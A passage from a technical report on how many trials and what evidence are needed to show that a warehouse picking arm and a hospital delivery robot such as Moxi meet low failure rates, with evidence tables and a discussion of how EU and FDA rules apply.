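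Keeping hazardous goods away from the arm can reduce the risk much further. Suppose the arm drops or dislodges something in 3.8% of picks, as the stowing robot did, and one item in 200 is dangerous if it breaks. If every such fall caused a breakage, a hazardous item would break about once in 5,300 picks, or twice a day, and the arm would almost certainly fail the test. If a check at the entrance let through one hazardous item in 100, there would be one such breakage in about 530,000 picks, or one every 44 days, and the arm would pass about 95% of the time. Adding a screen that contained 99 of every 100 breakages would reduce this to one uncontained breakage every 12 years, provided the screen worked independently of the check.

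Dense scenes take much longer to test. If they make up 1% of picks, the arm meets only 120 a day and needs about 250 days to reach 29,956. A slower arm may never reach that number. *Effective Online 3D Bin Packing with Lookahead Parcels* (2026) describes a packing system for which JD Logistics reports at least 1,500 parcels per arm per day. At that speed, the overall test would take 20 days and the dense-scene test more than five years.

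The assessor can set a looser limit for dense scenes because they are rare. Testing to a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 picks, or 25 days, and a robot at that limit would add at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 picks to the site's total. Testing to 1 in 100 would take only two and a half days, but the robot could then add one dangerous failure per 10,000 picks, which is the whole site's limit. Testers could also build dense bins, or a site with 50 identical arms could pool their picks and in five days reach the 29,956 needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

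### What a fleet can add

A fleet of 1,000 such robots makes 12 million picks a day. One day without a dangerous failure would rule out a rate of one per 4 million picks. The fleet works 3 million hours in 150 days, and 150 days without a dangerous failure would rule out a rate of one per million hours.

That calculation assumes that the robots are alike, the software stays the same and staff report every incident. The last assumption is the easiest to get wrong. If staff report only half of the incidents, it takes 300 days without a reported incident to support the same limit, and if they report one in ten, it takes more than four years.

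A vendor that updates its policy every month gets 600,000 hours per version, which is enough to rule out only dangerous failure rates above one per 200,000 hours. The double picks in Amazon's software comparison are a reason to check before adding hours from older versions, even if the new version does better on average.

Amazon's cells differ in layout, arm model and gripper, and fleets elsewhere probably do too. Suppose ten of the 1,000 robots have a badly aimed safety scanner. Those ten work only 30,000 hours in 150 days, so a clean record for the whole fleet is very weak evidence about them. The operator should report results by site and hardware version. It should also count how often people entered each cell, because an hour in which nobody came near the arm does not test its safety stop.

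Published fleet figures seldom include this information. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that Agility's Digit robots have moved more than 100,000 totes for the logistics company GXO, but that count alone doesn't give a failure rate. If the record also showed that no tote had caused a dangerous failure, it would rule out a rate above about one in 33,000 totes. All the deployment figures in the paper come from the companies themselves.

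A vendor also cannot use one kind of robot's record as evidence for another, for instance by citing Robin's record in support of a vision-language-action model. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) rated 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use and found that even the best met only a fraction of them. Individual ratings may be wrong because a language model made them, though the researchers compared it with expert judgement. The overall result is still a reason to ask for new field evidence.

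### The evidence package

The assessor could ask for the following evidence about the hypothetical arm. Items marked "rule" are requirements in EU machinery law or the robot-safety standards, and items marked "proposed" are in neither.

| Claim | Test | Number of trials | Passes if | Who checks | Retest after | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: the robot fills orders | random orders across all shifts | 1,000 picks | success rate meets the contract, counting every trial started | buyer | new software, gripper or goods | proposed |
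| Handling: wrong items stay in the station | run items the policy confuses past the barcode check | 299 items | check stops all of them | buyer | new scanner or packaging | proposed |
| Handling: hazardous goods stay away from the arm | slip excluded items into incoming totes | 299 items | staff or scanners remove all of them | independent assessor | new suppliers or a changed exclusion list | rule: reduce hazards by design first; proposed: test and number |
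| Handling: nothing dangerous breaks, leaks or falls | ordinary picks, with cameras and floor checks | 29,956 picks, more if many share a tote | no dangerous failure | independent assessor | new software, gripper or goods | rule: the machine must not drop or eject what it holds; proposed: test and number |
| Handling: the same in the densest scenes | real or rebuilt dense bins | 2,995 picks | no dangerous failure | independent assessor | as above, or if dense scenes become more common | proposed |
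| Protection: the arm stops when someone enters | hardware calculation, then timed stops with the heaviest load | 10 stops at each opening | required performance level, and standstill before a person can reach the arm | manufacturer, plus a notified body where the law requires one | new layout, speed, load or sensor | rule: performance level; proposed: 10 stops |
| Protection: people can clear jams safely | staff act out each kind of jam, including likely mistakes | every known kind | nobody is within reach while the arm can move | cell builder and maintenance staff | new kind of jam | rule: cover workers' mistakes; proposed: acting them out |
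| Protection: stops keep working across the fleet | incident logs and entry counts | 3 million hours on one software version | no dangerous failure of a stop | independent assessor | new software or safety hardware | proposed |

The arm can do ordinary work during most of these tests, so the main cost is paying people to check the floor and review the recordings. They should not work for the vendor, because the result depends on whether they notice one cracked bottle in several days of picks.

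Some retests should happen at regular intervals even if nobody has changed the system. Li and colleagues found that a sizeable share of the failures their 2023 model did not predict came from hardware faults such as worn suction cups. A vendor that fits new cups the day before the test will get a better result than the warehouse gets six months later. The assessor should run part of the test with cups near the end of their normal life, or have the operator replace cups on a schedule the test has covered.

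## Assessing a hospital fetch-and-deliver robot

A hospital robot makes far fewer picks than a warehouse arm, so observing enough of them to prove a low failure rate can take years rather than days. A hospital therefore has to rely more on safeguards and on limits to where the robot goes and what it carries.

### What hospital robots do now

Most hospital delivery robots carry things that people have loaded into them. At UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas, a nurse puts a portable heart monitor into one of the three locked drawers of a robot called Moxi. Moxi uses its arm for doors and lifts, according to Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*. In an early trial in Texas, Moxi also fetched supplies, but VentureBeat's *What Moxi the robot is learning from nurses in Texas* reports that those for each new patient came in preset boxes. The robot therefore did not have to find a dozen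 separate items among others.

Other robots work in much the same way. In *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments*, intensive-care staff at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia placed blood samples in a robot by hand, and laboratory workers had to come out to collect them. At a Chinese hospital described in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, staff load infusions into a robot's compartments before it drives a preprogrammed route. None of these accounts describes a robot that follows a nurse by camera, so a hospital that wants one has to rely on the tracking research described earlier.

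Evidence of robots picking medical items themselves comes mostly from laboratories. In *HoLLiECares*, a project on a robot for professional care, the robot could identify medicines, open drawers and put packs in place. Outlining translucent objects worked only partly. The project's own robot could not grasp soft objects, although another arm could. These ratings record whether a function worked, but not how often it failed. *A Telemedicine Robot System for Assisted and Independent Living* (2019) reports that its robot grasped a can, a medicine box and a water bottle, each in a different place, on the first attempt in 88% of trials, which is far too low for unsupervised work with medicines.

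The medical technology company BD (2026) and Diligent Robotics, which makes Moxi, have proposed giving the robot a larger role in delivering medicines. In one concept, Moxi carries medicines to and from BD's dispensing cabinets. In another, it brings a patient's own medicines to a clinician or to just outside the patient's room. BD describes the demonstrations as exploratory.

### Many deliveries, few failure rates

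Moxi robots have completed over 1.3 million tasks, their maker told Proof News. More than 300,000 of these were pharmacy deliveries made by July 2025, according to Diligent Robotics (2025). The totals don't measure how many items were wrong, damaged or late, or how often a person had to help. If staff loaded most of the drawers, the totals also provide no evidence about picking in clutter.

Children's Hospital Los Angeles told The Robot Report that Moxi had made more than 40,000 deliveries and saved over 16,000 hours of staff time. That is about 24 minutes per delivery, within the 20 to 26 minutes that Moxi's maker gives for the robot's average task. The hospital may have counted the robot's time as staff time saved, although a person might walk the route faster.

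Reports from nurses are less favourable. Staff at two MultiCare hospitals in Washington state told Proof News that Moxi got lost in corridors, needed help with lifts and eventually had a human handler. In one case it wedged a nurse into the corner of a lift, and she could not get out until the robot did. One hospital stopped using it in July 2024 and the other in August 2025. Diligent's chief executive replied that these early deployments had helped the company improve how the robot uses lifts. Proof News also asked 14 hospitals whether they still used Moxi. Five said yes and nine did not reply, so the number that have stopped is unknown.

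The hospital in Los Angeles, by contrast, has gone from two robots to three. Both accounts can be true, because a hospital made up of linked buildings with long corridors and many lifts is harder for a robot.

Research does little to fill the gap. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 systematic review, found operational indicators in three studies of hospital logistics. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* notes that few hospital robots have had long field tests, and mentions a 125-day pilot of a medicine-delivery robot. At 40 deliveries a day, even 125 days without an error would rule out only error rates above about 1 in 1,700 deliveries.

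*Effectiveness of mobile robots collecting vital signs and radiation dose rate*, a randomised trial, reports adverse events in 12 people (16.67%, which implies 72 participants), none related to the robot. Even if all 72 had used the robot, this result would rule out only rates of device-related harm above about 4% per patient.

### When the robot is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a machine as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar test, based on whether the manufacturer intends a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. A robot that only carries gowns or sealed medicines would not normally meet either test.

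Lim, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant*, tested a robot called Florence on a ward in Singapore. It measured blood pressure, blood oxygen and temperature, and delivered medicines that staff had already loaded. Taking these measurements would normally make such a robot a medical device, even though delivering medicines alone would not.

This seems backwards, since a wrong medicine can do more harm than a wrong temperature reading. The argument for the rule is that pharmacists and nurses remain responsible for checking medicines however they travel, and that without the rule every trolley and pneumatic tube would need approval as a medical device. But unlike a trolley, a robot that picks medicine from the shelf can pick the wrong one, so the argument then depends on staff actually checking what it brings. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025),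 in *Embodied AI*, consider existing rules insufficient for robots of this kind and call for mandatory testing and certification.

A robot that is not a medical device needs no FDA clearance, so an American hospital must rely on workplace-safety law, product liability and its own contract. In the EU, such a robot is ordinary machinery and falls under the Machinery Regulation described earlier.

The most relevant standard is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including "mobile servant robots" that travel and handle objects for people, and excludes medical devices and industrial robots. It requires designers to ensure that a robot's wrong decisions do not create an unacceptable risk of harm. This requirement is closer to the handling claim than anything in ISO 10218, but the standard doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. A robot that supplies nurses also doesn't clearly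 count as a "personal care" robot. ISO has drafted a revision that covers service robots in general, so a buyer should ask which edition a vendor's certificate refers to.

### The AI Act and the FDA's requests for test data

Medical devices stay under the AI Act's high-risk rules. As with machinery, the rules apply only to devices that need an outside assessment, which excludes most devices in the lowest risk class. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, complains in *AI omnibus* (2026) that medical device makers still face overlapping obligations while machinery makers do not.

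According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a manufacturer that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the rules start to apply on 2 August 2028 can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. A hospital that buys a robot in 2029 may therefore get one that never had to meet them. A vendor that regularly retrains its robot's policy should find the exemption hard to keep, but it may argue that retraining is not a significant design change. The hospital can avoid this dispute by writing the duties it wants into the contract.

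In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA asks manufacturers for test data kept separate from the training data, preferably from different clinical sites. The test data should represent the patients and conditions the device is intended for, and the results should include uncertainty and separate figures for relevant subgroups. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, and a vendor that cites it should give the version.

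These requests also suit a delivery robot that is not a medical device. Diligent Robotics (2026) says that Moxi's new software learns from the whole fleet's experience. If the fleet already operates in the buyer's hospital, the software may have trained on the same corridors where it is tested. A vendor could exclude one store room and one ward from training and test the robot there.

### Two years of fetches or a day of scanning

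Forty fetches a day is a realistic figure for one busy robot, rather than the 100 assumed in the earlier examples. The new Moxi runs for up to 18 hours a day, according to its maker, and at 20 to 26 minutes a task it could complete 41 to 54 tasks.

Suppose the hospital wants fewer than one wrong item in 10,000 fetches to reach a ward. At 40 fetches a day, that limit would still allow about one wrong item every eight months. To show with 95% confidence that the robot meets it, staff would need to observe 29,956 fetches without a wrong item, which would take 749 days. Any software update during that time would restart the count.

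If a barcode check misses no more than one wrong item in 1,000, the policy can take the wrong item in up to one fetch in ten and still meet the limit, because 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. Showing that the check is this good requires a test in which it stops all of 2,995 wrong items, which takes a little over eight hours at ten seconds per item. The result still holds after the vendor updates the policy, unless the new version makes a different kind of mistake that the check handles worse.

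No hospital would want a robot that went wrong four times a day, since staff would have to deal with each error. A sensible limit on the policy is therefore much stricter than the arithmetic requires, perhaps at most five wrong picks in 1,000 fetches, which would take 25 days to test.

Because there are two tests, the hospital should allow each only a 2.5% risk of error, which raises the number of wrong items needed for testing from 2,995 to 3,688. Five wrong picks in 1,000 fetches would then show that the policy picks the wrong item less than about once in 86 fetches. A wrong item would get through in at most one fetch in 86,000, or about once every six years.

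The wrong items in the test have to resemble those the robot would bring by mistake. In a crowded store room, the scanner may read the code of a pack next to the one in the gripper, so the robot should scan the item after lifting it clear of the shelf. The gripper may also hold two packs when the scanner reads only one. Testers should include both cases, along with packs with creased or missing codes. They should also use many products, because scanning the same 30 packs 100 times each would reveal almost nothing about errors in the database that links codes to products.

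### Mislabelled shelves and mislabelled packs

The multiplication also assumes that the same cause does not make both the policy and the check fail. Suppose a worker restocks the saline shelf with another fluid. A policy that selects bags by position will take the wrong one. A scanner that compares the code on the bag with the order will stop the delivery, but one that reads the shelf label instead will approve the wrong bag every time.

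A wrong label on the pack itself is harder to catch. Hospitals often repackage medicines and print their own labels. If one pack in 5,000 carries the wrong label, wrong medicines will reach wards at about that rate, twice the hospital's limit, however good the robot and the scanner are. Scanning the pack again at the bedside would not catch the error either, because the scanner would read the same wrong label.

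The hospital therefore also needs evidence about its labels. The policy and scanner together account for about 12% of the allowance of 1 in 10,000. To show that label errors stay within the rest, the pharmacy would have to check about 34,000 packs without finding a mismatch. Its existing records may already include that many checks. If they don't, the robot could carry only packs with the manufacturer's own label.

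### Hazards that a barcode cannot catch

A barcode check confirms which product the robot holds, but it cannot detect a cracked vial, a leaking bag or, if the code contains only a product number, an expired pack. Someone may slip on a leak in the corridor, and some cancer drugs are dangerous to touch. The hospital can have staff load such drugs and glass containers into a drawer by hand instead of using the arm.

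In a hospital, even failing to deliver an item can be dangerous. The nurses at MultiCare did not give Moxi blood samples because they feared that a late sample would be useless and they would have to draw blood again from a critically ill patient. *Use of Robots in Critical Care* reports that an older delivery cart, the TUG, carried neither urgent medicines nor controlled drugs, and that power supply and cart problems caused downtime. A hospital should likewise list the items its robot should not carry, and set a time limit after which a person fetches the item.

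In the Singapore study, people strained to reach Florence when it stopped too far from the bed, and nurses worried that frail patients could fall or spill their medicine. Of the patients who answered the survey, 87% considered the robot safe, but the study had admitted only patients without physical or cognitive impairments, which excluded those most likely to fall. A robot may also touch patients when it reaches for them, and the force limits for such contact may be too high for fragile skin because they come from pain tests on healthy adults.

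The robot's own movement is another hazard. A nurse in the Singapore study deliberately stepped in front of Florence, which braked suddenly and tipped a little. A robot moving at speed v, with reaction time t and braking rate a, needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. The infusion robot in the Chinese hospital moves at up to 2 metres a second. If such a robot reacts in half a second and brakes gently enough not to tip, say at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 3 metres. A nurse who steps out of a cubicle 1.5 metres ahead would be hit. At 1 metre a second, the robot would stop within 1 metre.

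Diligent says its first robots often had to move conservatively and that the new one, which processes its surroundings 10 to 15 times faster, can move with more confidence. Faster processing shortens reaction time but not braking distance. In the example, cutting the reaction time to a tenth would still leave a stopping distance of 2.1 metres. A hospital should therefore set the speed limit from measured stopping distances.

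### Lines and tubes that look like clutter

Infusion lines, oxygen tubes and catheters hang around a hospital bed where a robot has to pass or reach. They are thin, often transparent, and change shape, and a policy won't necessarily treat them differently from a stray packet. Dragging plastic film along does little harm in a warehouse, but the same arm movement at a bedside could pull a line out of a patient's vein. A laser scanner can miss a tube or a hand, and image editing can erase either one.

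No simple check like a barcode exists for this hazard. If the robot made 40 bedside deliveries a day, showing that it snags a line less than once in 10,000 visits would again take two years. A test with mannequins would have to reproduce how lines hang around real patients. Keeping the robot out of patient rooms is much easier. At Deaconess Hospital in Spokane, Moxi does not enter patient rooms or interact with patients, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Deaconess rolls out nurse robots amid staff shortages*. *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice* (Tietze and McBride, 2020), a case study of three pilot sites that the American Nurses Association produced with Diligent, concludes that such robots suit repetitive, low-risk tasks.

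The exclusion has to work even when the robot mistakes its position, as nurses say Moxi often did. A boundary drawn on the robot's own map is little use in that case. A closed door is better, as is a marker at the threshold that a separate sensor detects.

The arm creates a similar problem in the corridor, where patients also walk with drips on wheeled stands. Locking the arm in a folded position outside the store room would be safest, but a robot that presses lift buttons needs to use its arm there. The hospital could instead connect its lifts and doors to the robot by radio, but that costs money, and Diligent advertises Moxi as needing no changes to the building. If the arm has to work in corridors, the tests must include drip stands and tubing next to the lift buttons.

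### The evidence table

The table applies to a robot that takes items from a store-room shelf, checks their barcodes and drives them to a ward in a locked drawer. The labels "rule" and "proposed" mean the same as in the warehouse table, except that "rule" also covers medical device law. The picking and spill tests can use the same fetches. A new policy means repeating both, but the scanner test needs repeating only if the policy's mistakes change.

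| Claim | Test | Number of trials | Passes if | Conditions of use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: items arrive in time | ordinary fetches on every shift | 1,000 (25 days) | on-time rate meets the contract, with every call for help recorded | no urgent medicines or samples that are hard to replace | proposed |
| Handling: the policy seldom takes the wrong item | the same fetches, with removed items in some extra trials | the same 1,000 | at most 5 wrong picks | staff pick items the robot has not been tested on | rule: wrong decisions must not cause unacceptable risk; proposed: test and number |
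| Handling: the scanner stops wrong items | the policy's own mistakes, look-alikes, double picks, neighbouring codes in view | 3,688 wrong items of many kinds | it stops all of them | nothing leaves without a readable code; no override by one person alone | proposed |
| Handling: labels match contents | pharmacy checks of labelled packs | about 34,000 packs | no mismatch | otherwise only packs with the manufacturer's label | proposed |
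| Handling: nothing harmful spills or breaks | ordinary fetches, with checks of floor and drawers | 2,995 (75 days) | no harmful spill or breakage | staff load glass and hazardous drugs by hand | rule: the machine must not drop what it holds; proposed: test and number |
| Protection: the robot stops for people | hardware calculation, then people and dummies stepping out, some with walking frames or drip stands | 299 in varied places | required performance level; no contact and no tipping | speed limit set from measured stopping distance | rule: performance level and stability; proposed: 299 trials |
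| Protection: the robot stays away from patients' lines | attempts to send it into patient rooms, some with a false position on its map | 299 | it never crosses the threshold | no entry to patient rooms; arm folded outside the store room, or tested beside drip stands | rule: reduce hazards by design first; proposed: test and number |
| Any medical function, such as measuring vital signs | clinical evaluation for that function | depends on the function | regulator's or notified body's requirements, where they apply | only the patients and uses that the evaluation covered | rule: medical device law |
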